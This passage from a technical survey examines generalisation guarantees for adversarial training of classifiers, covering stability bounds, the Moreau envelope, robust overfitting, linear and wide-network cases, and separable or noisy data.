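Suppose the attack always returns a perturbation within distance e of an exact one. Xing and colleagues add a term of order eηT to their bound on the distance between the runs, and in their simulations the generalisation gap was larger whenever the attack was inexact. Xiao and colleagues obtain a similar term, but e is at most 2ε, so their bound has the same order for every attack.

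These are upper bounds, and a less accurate attack can make training more stable. For example, an attack that leaves every input unchanged has a large error, but training with it is ordinary gradient descent on a smooth loss. The ordinary stability bound also limits the expected robust gap, because the robust loss has the same Lipschitz constant. A small gap here means that the model is about as vulnerable on the training set as on new data.

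Stability depends on how abruptly the worst perturbation changes with the weights. One way to rule out jumps is to assume that the loss is strongly concave in the input. The worst perturbation is then unique and moves gradually, so the robust loss is smooth. If the concavity is at least μ, the gradient in the weights is H_w-Lipschitz in the weights and L_x-Lipschitz in the input, and the gradient in the input is L_w-Lipschitz in the weights, then the robust loss has smoothness constant H_w + L_xL_w/μ. *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2021) assumes strong concavity, and Xiao and colleagues explain that the ordinary bound then applies with the new constant. But the assumption fails even for a linear classifier with logistic loss. That loss is convex in the input, so its maximum lies on the boundary of the perturbation set and can jump to the opposite side as the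 weights change.

Training can also update the model and the perturbation together. In the one-dimensional example, suppose both models start with the perturbation at zero. The exact attack moves the perturbations to −0.1 and 0.1, which are 0.2 apart. A single gradient step of size 1 on the perturbation moves them only to −0.0005 and 0.0005, so the two models train on nearly the same input. If every update is a smooth function of the current weights and perturbation, no single step can turn an arbitrarily small difference into a large one. Existing differences can still compound over many steps, as they can for any nonconvex loss.

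Free adversarial training uses each gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation, and it repeats each batch a few times so that the perturbation can become harmful. Cheng and colleagues (2024) analyse its stability and conclude that it can have a smaller generalisation gap than training that completes the attack before each weight update, though a smaller gap does not by itself mean a lower robust test error.

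The projected gradient attack does the opposite, because it uses only the sign of the gradient. If a coordinate of the gradient is 0.000001 for one model and −0.000001 for another, an attack step of size α moves the two inputs 2α apart, just as it would for large gradients. Tian and Mao (2025) call this property the expansiveness of the attack, base their bounds on it, and identify the sign function as a source of instability. They analyze the attack used in training rather than the exact robust loss. The exact loss still has kinks, however, and a more accurate attack without the sign function would approximate them again.

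The lower-bound construction also depends on a dataset in which all examples but one are identical, which a typical distribution would almost never produce. On-average stability, which Wang, Liu and Gao use, gives such datasets little weight. Hosseini and colleagues (2025) study training over a network of agents that each have their own data and repeatedly average their weights with their neighbours. Averaging cannot increase the largest distance between corresponding agents in the two runs, but it does not remove the kinks, and their bound still grows with ε and T.

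### Removing the extra term with a Moreau envelope

The instability comes from gradient steps that overshoot a kink. The exact minimiser of a strongly convex risk is stable even when the loss has kinks, because replacing one example moves it by at most 2L/(pn), where p is the strong convexity constant. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to remove the extra term.

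Their tool is the Moreau envelope, which replaces a function by the lowest value it can reach nearby, with a penalty for distance:

M(u) = min over w of [R_n(w) + (p/2)‖w − u‖²]

For the function |w| and p = 10, the envelope is 5u² when u is between −0.1 and 0.1, and |u| − 0.05 elsewhere. The kink has become a parabola, and the minimum is still at zero. In general the envelope has the same minimisers as R_n, so training on it does not change the target.

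Let w(u) be the weights that attain the minimum. The stability argument for a convex robust loss has three steps.

1. The penalty makes the inner problem strongly convex. Replacing one training example therefore moves w(u) by at most 2L/(pn).
2. The gradient of the envelope is p(u − w(u)), so at any fixed u the replacement changes it by at most 2L/n.
3. The envelope is convex with smoothness p, so gradient steps of size η ≤ 1/p on the same envelope never move two runs apart. Each step then adds at most 2ηL/n to the distance, from the change in the gradient.

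After T steps on u, the two models are at most 2ηLT/n apart, the same bound as for a smooth loss. In the one-dimensional example with p = 10, the inner minimiser is w = 0 for both models, and they move towards each other instead of swapping sides.

The envelope smooths the average loss as a whole, whereas an older method smooths each example's loss separately. The difference matters because, according to Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, the older method takes on the order of n^4.5 steps to become stable and would have to keep a separate copy of the network for each example or batch.

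The argument extends to some nonconvex losses. If the ordinary loss has smoothness H_w, adding (H_w/2)‖w‖² makes both the ordinary and robust losses convex for every input. Any p above H_w then makes the inner problem strongly convex. With decreasing step sizes, the bound is of order T^q/n, compared with T^q(ε + 1/n) for ordinary SGD.

But training still has to solve the inner problem, which has kinks. If the solver's answer is within distance e of the exact minimiser, the bound on the gap gains a term of 2Lp · e · ηT, so e must be of order 1/(pn) to keep the rate. The proof uses SGD, whose error after N inner steps is at most (L + pD)/(p√N), where D is the diameter of the set of allowed weights. Guaranteeing an error of 1/(pn) this way therefore takes at least L²n² steps. With L = 1 and 50,000 pictures, that is 2.5 billion single-example steps, or 50,000 epochs, for each update of u. The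 experiments on robust overfitting ran for 200 epochs in total. An error this small in the inner problem is sufficient but not necessary, because the solver may make similar errors in the two runs. Even so, the guarantee does not cover the networks in the experiments.

In practice, the method runs SGD on the penalised loss and sets u to a running average of the weights. On SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ε = 8/255, robust test accuracy fell late in training with SGD alone but not with this method. The table gives robust test accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with and without extra unlabelled images. TRADES is a loss that penalises changes in the network's output under attack.

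| Loss | Optimiser | Original data | With additional data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust loss | SGD | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Robust loss | Moreau envelope | 51.66% | 59.14% |
| TRADES | SGD | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| TRADES | Moreau envelope | 55.23% | 62.76% |

The envelope adds less than one point for the robust loss that the theory describes and about 3.3 points for TRADES. Additional data adds about 7.5 points in every row. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues argue that the two gains adding up supports their theory, since the bound is a sum of a term in ε and a term in 1/n. However, the gains from any two improvements that do not interfere with each other would also add up.

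Their toy experiment estimates the centre w of a ten-dimensional Gaussian distribution with the loss ‖w − z‖₁, using between 10 and 100,000 observations z. They report that the gap of their method converges to zero as n grows, but the gap of SGD does not. Uniform convergence rules out the claim about SGD. For each coordinate, the expected difference between the true and the empirical average of |w − z| is at most about 1.6/√n, even for the worst w. Over ten coordinates this is at most about 16/√n, or 0.05 at n = 100,000, for any algorithm. A persistent gap above that level would have to come from the way it was estimated, for instance from a small test set. So in low dimensions, the gap can shrink with n even when the stability bound does not.

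### Does the extra term explain robust overfitting?

Xiao and colleagues (2022) propose that it does. They add the usual limit on the optimisation error to their stability bound. With D now the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, the excess robust risk is at most

2L L_x ε ηT + 2L²ηT/n + D²/(ηT) + L²η

The third term falls as training proceeds and the first two rise, so the sum has a minimum. With D = L = L_x = 1, n = 50,000 and ε = 8/255, the minimum is at ηT = 4 with the attack and ηT = 158 without it. On this account, ordinary training also overfits eventually, but the attack makes overfitting start 40 times earlier. Averaging the weights over the run halves the first two terms, because the average distance along a steadily growing path is half the final distance.

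They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and ε from 2/255 to 10/255. Late in training, robust test accuracy fell faster when ε was larger. The decline was closer to linear in T at small ε and closer to √T at large ε. They also continued training a robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 50 epochs and again saw training accuracy rise while test accuracy fell.

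The dependence on ε is the best evidence for the explanation, since the general √T bound does not predict it. But a larger ε also makes the robust classification problem harder and changes which features the network can use, so other explanations predict a change in the same direction. An upper bound that grows with T also does not show that the gap itself grows, since the gap could stay constant or shrink.

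The lower bounds do not supply what is missing, because they concern the distance between weights. In the construction above, one run stays at w = 0 and the other moves a distance of ηε√T. The weights that moved are negative, so the robust loss max{0, εw₁, εw₂, …} is almost exactly zero in both runs. The loss on the odd example hardly changes either, so training on these data has practically no generalisation gap even though the weights are unstable.

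The extra term also fails to predict when most of the robust overfitting happens in the standard schedule. In that schedule, the learning rate is 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. A term proportional to the sum of the step sizes reaches about 95% of its final value in the first 100 epochs, and a term proportional to √(Σ ηₜ²) grows by only 0.25% after that. But robust overfitting sets in around epoch 100, when the learning rate drops and both bounds nearly stop growing. This does not contradict the bounds, which may be very loose in the early epochs. The runs with a fixed learning rate also show that overfitting does not require a drop.

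Kinks alone cannot explain the difference between ordinary and adversarial training. ReLU networks have kinks in their weights even without an attack, so the general non-smooth analysis gives no better guarantee for ordinary training, which suffers far less from overfitting. Xiao and colleagues assume that the ordinary loss is smooth, citing results that very wide ReLU networks are nearly smooth. If that justification holds, the size of the gradient jumps at the kinks matters more than their existence, and the relevant quantity is L_xε, which Xiao and colleagues do not measure.

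Xiao, Zhang and colleagues compared optimisers, which gives more direct evidence about the cause of robust overfitting. At every step, the proximal point method sets u to the inner minimiser w(u). For convex losses it has the same kind of stability guarantee as the Moreau method, but on networks it performed about as well as SGD and did not reduce robust overfitting. Plain weight averaging has no such guarantee for losses with kinks, yet it reached about the same robust accuracy as the Moreau method. The benefit therefore seems to come from the averaging, not from the step that removes the kink term from the proof. The comparison is informal, since networks are not convex and neither the proximal point method nor the Moreau method solved its inner problem exactly, but it weakens the case that the kink term causes robust overfitting.

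## When does an algorithm-dependent bound beat 1/√n?

Even when a stability bound on the generalization gap shrinks like 1/n, the resulting bound on the excess robust risk usually shrinks only like 1/√n. It reaches 1/n if the problem has a favourable feature, such as a model with almost no robust loss. Linear classifiers are a good example of the 1/√n rate because uniform convergence and stability bounds both apply to them with known constants.

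### Linear classifiers: the same rate from both approaches

Take linear classifiers with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, inputs of Euclidean norm at most X, an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε, and a convex, decreasing loss φ with Lipschitz constant 1. The robust loss is φ(y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁), and its gradient in w is φ′ times the vector yx − ε sign(w). Since sign(w) can have length √d, the robust loss has Lipschitz constant

L = X + ε√d

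The upper bound of Yin and colleagues contains the same sum. Under this bound, the robust Rademacher complexity is at most LW/√n, so the classifier with the lowest empirical robust risk has an expected excess robust risk of at most 2LW/√n.

For gradient descent from w = 0, we can add the stability terms of Bassily and colleagues to the standard bound on the optimisation error. The average of the weights over the run then has an expected excess robust risk of at most

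2L²η√T + 4L²ηT/n + W²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2

As before, the first term, which comes from the kinks, does not shrink with n if T = n and η is of order 1/√n. With T = n² and η = W/(Ln^(3/2)), the first three terms are 2, 4 and 1/2 times LW/√n, and the fourth is negligible. The total is about 6.5LW/√n, which has the same rate and the same √d factor as the uniform convergence bound. Xing and colleagues suggest the same schedule for adversarial training but call it impractical.

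This bound requires at least order n² steps to give the 1/√n rate. To reduce the optimisation error to order LW/√n, the step sizes must add up to order W√n/L. To keep the kink term at that level, the squares of the step sizes must add up to at most order W²/(L²n). The squares of T numbers with sum s add up to at least s²/T, so T must be at least order n².

A single pass of stochastic gradient descent avoids this problem because it uses each example only once. Every gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the robust risk, so the proof does not need stability. With η = W/(L√n), the averaged weights have an expected excess robust risk of at most LW/√n after only n steps.

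No analysis can improve the exponent for this problem. Suppose X = 10, d = 784 and ε = 0.1, and every input is the same grey image of norm X, labelled +1 with probability q. A classifier with equal positive weights and norm W has an average robust margin of W[(2q − 1)X − ε√d]. This is positive only if 2q − 1 exceeds 0.28, and otherwise w = 0 is better. With W = 1, let the loss be max(0, 13 − margin), which is linear over all attainable margins. If 2q − 1 is 0.96/√n above or below 0.28, the sample favours the wrong choice about 16% of the time, and a wrong choice adds 0.96WX/√n to the expected loss. So for every algorithm, one of these two distributions gives an average excess loss of at least about 0.15WX/√n. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues cite a general lower bound of order LW/√n for convex losses, which Nemirovski and Yudin proved in 1983.

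For general convex losses, the advantage of algorithm-dependent analysis is in how the bound depends on the dimension d. According to Bassily and colleagues, uniform convergence over arbitrary convex losses can be no faster than √(d/n) in the worst case, which is 0.28 for d = 784 and n = 10,000. Their bound for gradient descent depends on d only through L. This advantage disappears for linear classifiers, because the Rademacher bound also depends on norms rather than directly on d.

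Uniform convergence can even give a tighter bound than an algorithm-dependent analysis. If ‖w‖₁ ≤ W, the adversary adds only εW/√n to the complexity, but the stability bound for ordinary gradient descent still contains L = X + ε√d. To benefit from the ℓ₁ constraint, an algorithm-dependent analysis would need a different algorithm whose steps suit the ℓ₁ norm.

### Adding a penalty

The next option is to minimise R_n(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², which is strongly convex, so the earlier stability bound for exact minimisers applies. To derive it, let a be the distance between the minimisers for two training sets that differ in one example.

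1. On each training set, the objective at its own minimiser is lower than at the other by at least (λ/2)a².
2. Adding these two inequalities cancels everything except the two examples that differ. What remains is at most 2La/n.
3. Hence λa² ≤ 2La/n, so a ≤ 2L/(λn) and β ≤ 2L²/(λn).

*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses this kind of result for any strongly convex penalty, not only the squared norm.

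For a fixed λ, the expected gap shrinks like 1/n. In the running example L = 12.8, so with λ = 1 and n = 10,000 the gap is at most 0.033. But the penalty also pulls the solution away from the best classifier, and the expected excess robust risk is at most

2L²/(λn) + λW²/2

At λ = 1 and W = 1, the second term is 0.5 for every n. The two terms are equal at λ = 2L/(W√n), where their sum is 2LW/√n, which equals the uniform convergence bound.

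The table compares the bounds on the expected excess robust risk for L = 12.8, W = 1 and n = 10,000.

| Method | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimiser of R_n, by uniform convergence | 2LW/√n | 0.26 |
| n² steps of gradient descent, by stability | 6.5LW/√n | 0.83 |
| Exact minimiser with the best penalty, by stability | 2LW/√n | 0.26 |
| One pass of stochastic gradient descent | LW/√n | 0.13 |

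Sometimes the attack itself provides the curvature. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) shows this for least-squares regression under a Euclidean attack. Let r(w) be the root-mean-square prediction error, and suppose the errors are Gaussian. For half the squared error as the loss, we can write the robust risk as

½(r(w) + √(2/π) ε‖w‖)² + ½(1 − 2/π)ε²‖w‖²

The first part is convex, and the second acts like a penalty with λ = (1 − 2/π)ε², or about 0.36ε². This penalty creates no bias because it is part of the risk that training is meant to minimise. If the gradients stay below L, the excess risk can then shrink like L²/(λn), by the earlier argument for the Bernstein condition.

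But a weak attack provides little curvature. At ε = 0.1, λ is only 0.0036, so with L = W = 1, 2L²/(λn) is smaller than LW/√n only when n exceeds about 300,000.

### Wide networks are almost convex

Zhang and colleagues extend the stability argument to networks with one hidden layer of m units. They fix each output weight at ±1/√m and train only the hidden weights, now denoted w. The activation function has slope at most 1, and its slope changes by at most H times the change in its argument. These conditions allow a smoothed ReLU but not the ordinary ReLU. The loss is the logistic loss φ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), where t is the margin. Their only assumption about the data distribution or the size of the perturbations is that all perturbed inputs have bounded norm.

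The robust loss is again Lipschitz in the weights, with a constant L equal to the largest norm of a perturbed input. Under an ℓ∞ attack, L can be as large as X + ε√d, so it has the same √d factor as for linear classifiers.

Such a network is not convex in its weights, but it gets closer to convex as it gets wider. For any two weight vectors w and w′,

R_n(w′) ≥ R_n(w) + ⟨∇R_n(w), w′ − w⟩ − (HL²/(2√m)) ‖w′ − w‖²

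For a convex function, the last term would be zero. Replacing a hidden unit by its linear approximation causes an error of at most H/2 times the squared change in the unit's input. The output weight multiplies this error by 1/√m, and summing over all units gives the last term. The inequality still holds with the maximum over perturbations, because the adversary can use the worst perturbation for w against w′.

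The proof then follows the convex case, with two changes. A shared step can stretch the squared distance between two runs by a factor of 1 + 2HL²η/√m, and an inexact attack can add 4ξη to it. After T steps, the squared distance is at most

exp(1 + 2HL²ηT/√m) · (4L²η²T + 4L²η²T²/n² + 4ξηT)

up to replacing T by T + 1. If √m is at least HL²η(T + 1), the exponential factor is at most e³, or about 20. The distance is then of order Lη√T + LηT/n + √(ξηT). With a perfect attack, this is the convex bound again, and it allows a constant step size. General nonconvex bounds need steps that shrink like 1/t. For a network of given width, the condition is a form of early stopping, since it limits ηT to about √m/(HL²).

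### The slope of the logistic loss

By the usual argument, β = L · (largest distance) bounds the expected gap. Zhang and colleagues improve on this by using the fact that the slope of the logistic loss at margin t, which is 1/(1 + e^t) in absolute value, is never larger than the loss itself. At a margin of 5, for example, both are about 0.0067. Moving the weights by a distance a therefore changes the robust loss by at most La times its value, so a small loss changes only slightly.

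With this inequality, swapping a training example for a fresh one gives E[R(f̂)] − E[R_n(f̂)] ≤ β E[R(f̂)], and hence

E[R(f̂)] ≤ E[R_n(f̂)] / (1 − β)

The stability constant now multiplies the loss. If β = 1/11, the expected robust risk is at most 1.1 times the expected training loss. If the expected training loss is 0.001, the gap is at most 0.0001, whereas the usual argument gives a bound of about 0.09.

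The same inequality also improves the bound for regularised linear classifiers. With the logistic loss and λ = 22L²/n, β is 1/11. The expected robust risk is then at most 1.1R(w*) + 12L²W²/n for any comparison classifier w* of norm W. The best penalty is of order 1/n instead of 1/√n, and if w* has almost no robust loss, the excess risk is also of order 1/n.

### How n² steps give 1/n

To bound the training loss of the network, let w* be any comparison network and D its distance from the starting weights. For at least one step t of the run, the proof gives

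E[R(w_t)] ≤ (1/(1 − β)) · [R(w*) + D²/(ηT) + L²η/2 + ξ]

Zhang and colleagues choose η = c/(L²√T), where c is a small constant. The bound then becomes 1.1R(w*) plus terms of order L²D²/√T and 1/√T, if T is at most of order n² and 1/ξ², and m is at least of order T.

These limits keep β fixed. With this step size, the three parts of β are of order c, c√T/n and √(cξ√T), and none of them grows if T ≤ n² and ξ ≤ 1/√T. More steps reduce the remaining terms, so the rate in n depends on how T grows with n. If R(w*) is close to zero, the bound shrinks like 1/√n when T = n and like 1/n when T = n².

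The fast rate comes from multiplying β by a training loss that goes to zero. Training does not become more stable as n grows, since β is 1/11 at every n and by itself would allow a gap of 0.09 however large the sample.

We can work out the constants from the proof. For T = n² and a perfect attack, c is about 0.007, and the bound is about

1.1R(w*) + 153L²D²/n

The width must be at least 0.00005H²n², or about 5,000 units for H = 1 and n = 10,000. This bound is smaller than the slow bound LD/√n only when n exceeds 23,000(LD)². For LD = 12.8, that is about 3.8 million examples.

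### When no network is nearly perfect

If the best robust loss is 0.2, the bound tends to 1.1 × 0.2 = 0.22, so it allows an excess of 0.02 even with unlimited data. A best loss this large is realistic. If a tenth of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, the lowest possible logistic loss is 0.33 even without an attack, and the factor 1.1 then allows an excess of 0.03.

The excess vanishes only if β also shrinks. Zhang and colleagues give two parameter choices that make β of order τ, the target accuracy.

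- With n = 1/τ, T = 1/τ² and η of order 1/T, the expected gap is at most about 1/n times the training loss. But ηT stays constant, so the term D²/(ηT) does not shrink, and training may stop far from a good network. A fixed penalty λ has the same weakness.
- With n = 1/τ², T = 1/τ⁴ and η of order τ/√T, ηT grows like 1/τ. The excess is then of order τ, which is 1/√n. In terms of n, this is T = n² and η of order n^(−3/2), the same schedule as for linear classifiers.

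The theorem also covers the cases in between. At T = n², β is about 13L²ηT/n. Choosing ηT to balance βR(w*) with D²/(ηT) gives an excess of about

7.8LD √(R(w*)/n)

once n is large enough for β to be below 1/11. So the rate is 1/√n whenever the best robust loss is a positive constant. As that loss falls towards zero, the best ηT rises until it reaches the limit of order n, and the 1/n term takes over. The localised uniform bound for smooth losses depends on the lowest risk in the same way.

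Without an adversary, the kink term η√T disappears. Zhang and colleagues note that gradient descent then has an excess of order 1/√n when ηT is of order √n. At a fixed step size, this takes order √n steps. For n = 10,000, that is about a hundred steps, compared with 100 million in the robust case. In this analysis, training takes far longer with an adversary, but the excess is still of order 1/√n.

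### A single pass over the data

Zhang and colleagues also analyse stochastic adversarial training with a new example at every step. For at least one step, the expected robust risk is at most

R(w*) + D²/(ηn) + L²η/2 + ξ

The factor 1.1 disappears because the proof doesn't use stability. The best step size is of order 1/√n and gives an excess of 1.4LD/√n, whatever the value of R(w*).

Their inequality for the slope gives a faster bound here too, although they do not use it for this algorithm. The term L²η/2 allows for the length of the gradient. By the inequality, the squared length is at most L² times the robust loss, so this term shrinks as the loss does. The step size then need not shrink with n. With η = 0.18/L², the same proof gives

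1.1R(w*) + 4.8L²D²/n + ξ

This requires a width of at least 0.03H²n². The table evaluates these bounds on the excess for LD = 1 and a perfect attack.

| Training | R(w*) | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n² full-batch steps, β fixed at 1/11 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.0015 | 0.00015 |
| n² full-batch steps, β fixed at 1/11 | 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| n² full-batch steps, best step size | 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.011 | 0.0035 |
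| One pass, η of order 1/√n | Any | 0.014 | 0.0045 | 0.0014 |
| One pass, fixed η | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |

A single pass gives better guarantees than the n²-step run, both when the best loss is zero and when it is 0.2. The full-batch stability proof therefore needs the n² steps, but the fast rate does not. The fast bounds all rely on a comparison network with almost no robust loss.

These algorithm-dependent bounds do improve on the known uniform bounds in another way, because they have no factor of √(md), the square root of the number of weights. Applying the weight-space cover from earlier to all networks within distance D of the start introduces this factor into the complexity bound. With 5,000 hidden units and d = 784, the factor is about 2,000, and the complexity bound is in the hundreds at n = 10,000. The factor doesn't prove that uniform convergence fails here, since a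 better proof might remove it.

### Computing cost and attack precision

Each full-batch step attacks all n training inputs, so n² steps require n³ attacks. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, T = n² means 2.5 billion passes through the data, compared with 200 in the experiments on robust overfitting.

The attack must also be very precise. In the low-loss case, ξ may be at most of order 1/n, or 0.0001 at n = 10,000. The second parameter choice for nonzero loss needs ξ of order n^(−3/2), or 0.000001. These requirements come from the term √(ξηT) in the stability bound, which is 10 when ηT = n = 10,000 and ξ = 0.01. The term arises because two nearly identical networks may receive different perturbations that are both within ξ of the worst, and the resulting gradients can push the networks apart at every step. In the single-pass bound, ξ only adds to the risk, so an error of 0.01 in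 the attack raises the bound by 0.01. Zhang and colleagues treat ξ as a parameter that more computation can reduce, but projected gradient descent on a network is not guaranteed to reach either level of precision.

They also apply the Moreau envelope to these networks, which removes the terms η√T and √(ξηT) from the stability bound. The final guarantee still has the same form, with the factor 1.1 and a rate of 1/√T for T up to order n², because the envelope can lie below the robust loss by about L²/2 times its smoothing parameter, and this parameter must be at least η. To allow T = n², each inner solution's objective value must be within order n^(−3) of the minimum, which is about a trillionth at n = 10,000.

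The envelope helps more with the slow rate of 1/√n, which takes only order n outer steps if ηT is of order √n and the smoothing parameter is of order 1/√n. But most of the computation goes into solving the inner problems. In the convex case, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues count order n² gradient steps in total, as many as for the original method.

### Which weights to keep

The guarantee applies to the best step of the run, not the last. Without further assumptions, the robust training loss may not fall at every step, because gradient steps can overshoot its kinks. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected gap is small for at least one step in the last tenth of the run, with an additional factor of 17 in the bound. If the inner problems are solved exactly, the envelope version also has a guarantee for its final weights.

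A user doesn't know which step is best, and choosing by training loss could favour an overfitted network. Held-out data would help, but a simpler rule is to choose a step at random, using weights from the proof that differ by at most a factor of about e. The proof bounds the average of the risks over all steps under these weights, so the theorem's bound for the best step also holds for the expected risk of a step chosen this way.

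All of these bounds are on averages over training sets. Zhang and colleagues mention that Feldman and Vondrak's theorem can turn stability into a high-probability bound, but that bound would lose the fast rate because it includes a sampling term of order 1/√n. Markov's inequality preserves the fast rate in the low-loss case. If the expected robust risk is at most 0.015, then with probability at least 95% over training sets, the robust risk is at most 20 times that bound, or 0.3.

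### The need for a good start

The distance D matters as much as the rate. The network's output on any perturbed input changes by at most LD between the start and w*. If the starting network outputs zero everywhere, w* cannot have a margin above LD, so its robust loss is at least log(1 + e^(−LD)). This lower bound is 0.31 at LD = 1, and a loss of 0.0001 requires LD to be at least 9.2.

The theorem holds for every w*, so we can choose the distance that gives the smallest bound. At n = 10,000, starting from zero, that bound is about 0.18 for the full-batch run and 0.02 for the single pass with fixed steps, compared with 0.015 and 0.0005 when LD = 1 and the loss is zero. The rate is still 1/n up to logarithms if margins on the data can grow in proportion to LD, but the constant is much larger.

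A random start may be even less suitable. Very wide networks can train in a "lazy" regime, in which the weights stay so close to their random start that the network is almost a linear function of them. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Wang, Ullah and colleagues that adversarial robustness conflicts with this regime. So there may be no network with low robust loss within a fixed distance of a random start.

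One suggestion is to start from a pre-trained model. The theorem allows any starting weights that don't depend on the n training examples, because the stability proof compares two training runs that start from the same point. Pre-training on other data satisfies this condition. The 1/n rate then applies only to the training that follows, and n does not count the pre-training data that made the starting weights good.

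Earlier guarantees for adversarially trained networks assumed that the data were separable or that a robust network existed. The general theorem of Zhang and colleagues needs neither assumption, but the 1/n rate requires a similar one, that a nearly perfect robust network exists close to the initialization.

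## What do we learn by following adversarial training on a specified kind of data?

A third kind of analysis assumes a model of the data, such as two classes that a linear classifier can separate, and tracks the weights during adversarial training to find which classifier they approach. It can then study the robust risk of that classifier directly, without uniform convergence over a class of classifiers or the stability constant β. The results can be much sharper, but they hold only for data that fit the assumed model.

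### Separable data

If a linear classifier can separate the training set, let γ be the largest margin, the greatest distance that any such classifier can keep between its boundary and all n training inputs while placing each input on the correct side. The data remain separable under a Euclidean attack of radius ε < γ. No finite weight vector then minimises the empirical robust risk, because scaling up a robust separator always lowers this risk. The weights grow without limit, so their direction is what matters.

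*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) shows that, in adversarial training with the exponential loss, the direction of the weights approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier. Ordinary gradient descent has the same limit, because a Euclidean attack reduces every point's distance to the decision boundary by ε for any weight direction. Adversarial training can approach this limit faster. After T steps, the angle to the limit shrinks like 1/log T in ordinary training and can shrink like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, in adversarial training. After a million steps, these rates give about 0.07 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

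The part of w perpendicular to the limit direction stays bounded, so the angle between w and that direction shrinks like 1/‖w‖. In ordinary training the loss and its gradient soon become tiny, so ‖w‖ grows only like log T. An attack with ε just below γ leaves a robust margin of at most (γ − ε)‖w‖, which keeps the loss high, so w grows faster. The 1/√T rate requires γ − ε to shrink like 1/√T, so the user would have to know γ in advance.

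An ℓ∞ attack also changes the limit, which becomes the unit vector w that maximizes the smallest value of y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ over the training set. If the only examples are (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1, the limit is proportional to (2 − ε, 1 − ε) for ε below 1. At ε = 0.5 it is proportional to (1.5, 0.5), and from ε = 1 up to 2 the second coordinate has zero weight. Dan and colleagues' best robust classifier for Gaussian classes shrinks the class centre in the same way.

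Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, study how long training takes to reach a margin of ε. One of their examples has a single input (1, 0) with label +1 and starting weights (0, c). Take c = 10 and ε = 0.9. Ordinary gradient descent never changes the second weight, and the first grows like log T. It has to reach 20.6, which takes about 900 million steps at η = 1. Adversarial training also shrinks the second weight, because the attack pushes the input in the direction opposite to w. It needs fewer than 300 steps at η = 0.05. (The published lower bound for ordinary training on this example is too large, but the time does grow exponentially with c.)

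The gradient steps matter as much as the attack. Charles and colleagues also consider a learner that collects all the attacked examples so far and switches to an arbitrary classifier that separates them. Even with two training points, this learner may need exponentially many rounds in d to reach a given margin.

### Rates in steps and rates in examples

For the logistic loss, Charles and colleagues show that the empirical robust risk falls at least as fast as log²T/T after T training steps, up to a factor that depends on γ and ε. This is a rate for optimisation on a fixed training set, not a fast rate for generalisation to new data. Once the average robust loss falls below log 2/n, no single loss can reach log 2, so every training example is classified correctly under all allowed perturbations. The number of steps needed to guarantee this therefore grows with n. With γ = 0.2, ε = 0.1, inputs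 of norm at most 1 and n = 10,000, the theorem requires about two billion steps.

Their analysis of a simpler algorithm, a robust version of the perceptron, does lead to a rate in n. It leaves w alone if the current example is robustly right and otherwise adds yx − εw/‖w‖. Let w* be the maximum-margin classifier with length 1. Each update raises ⟨w, w*⟩ by at least γ − ε and raises ‖w‖² by at most (1 + ε)². After k updates, therefore,

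k(γ − ε) ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ √k (1 + ε)

so k is at most ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))², which is 121 for the values above.

Now suppose w* has margin γ on every example the distribution can produce, and the algorithm makes one pass through n fresh examples. It tests its current weights on each example before training on it, so the expected number of updates equals the sum of the expected robust error rates along the run. The weights at a randomly chosen step therefore have an expected robust error of at most 121/n, or about 0.012 at n = 10,000. As in the earlier cases, this fast rate requires a perfect robust classifier to exist.

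### Noisy labels

Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, drop the assumption of separable data and allow any pattern of wrong labels. A halfspace is a linear classifier. Let OPT be the lowest robust error of any halfspace. The main assumption is that the inputs do not pile up near any hyperplane, which holds for standard Gaussian inputs. Adversarial training with a convex loss then reaches a robust error of order √OPT under a Euclidean attack. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the order is

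d^(1/4) √OPT + √d · OPT

up to logarithms. For OPT = 0.01 and d = 784, these are 0.1 and 0.81, ignoring constants, so the ℓ∞ guarantee is worse than guessing.

The square root comes from the convex loss. If the weight vector of the best halfspace is scaled to length ρ, a fraction of about 1/ρ of the inputs lie so close to the attacked boundary that each has a constant loss. The fraction OPT that the halfspace gets wrong have a loss of order ρ each. The sum 1/ρ + ρ · OPT is smallest at ρ = 1/√OPT, where it equals 2√OPT. A sigmoidal loss is not convex, but it stays bounded on badly wrong examples, so the guarantee improves to order OPT for Euclidean attacks and, in the worst case, d^(1/4) · OPT for ℓ∞ attacks.

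These limits remain even with unlimited data. A finite sample adds terms of order 1/√n, which Zou and colleagues derive from robust Rademacher complexity. They track the weights only to show that gradient descent reaches a good solution without leaving a ball of known size, and the 1/√n terms come from uniform convergence over that ball.

The assumption on the inputs makes an efficient algorithm possible. Zou and colleagues cite a hardness result that rules out efficient learning to within a constant factor of OPT for arbitrary distributions, even without an attack. The problem is easier if every label is flipped with the same probability. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) shows that efficient robust learning is then possible for any ℓₚ attack.

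### Fitting wrong labels without harm

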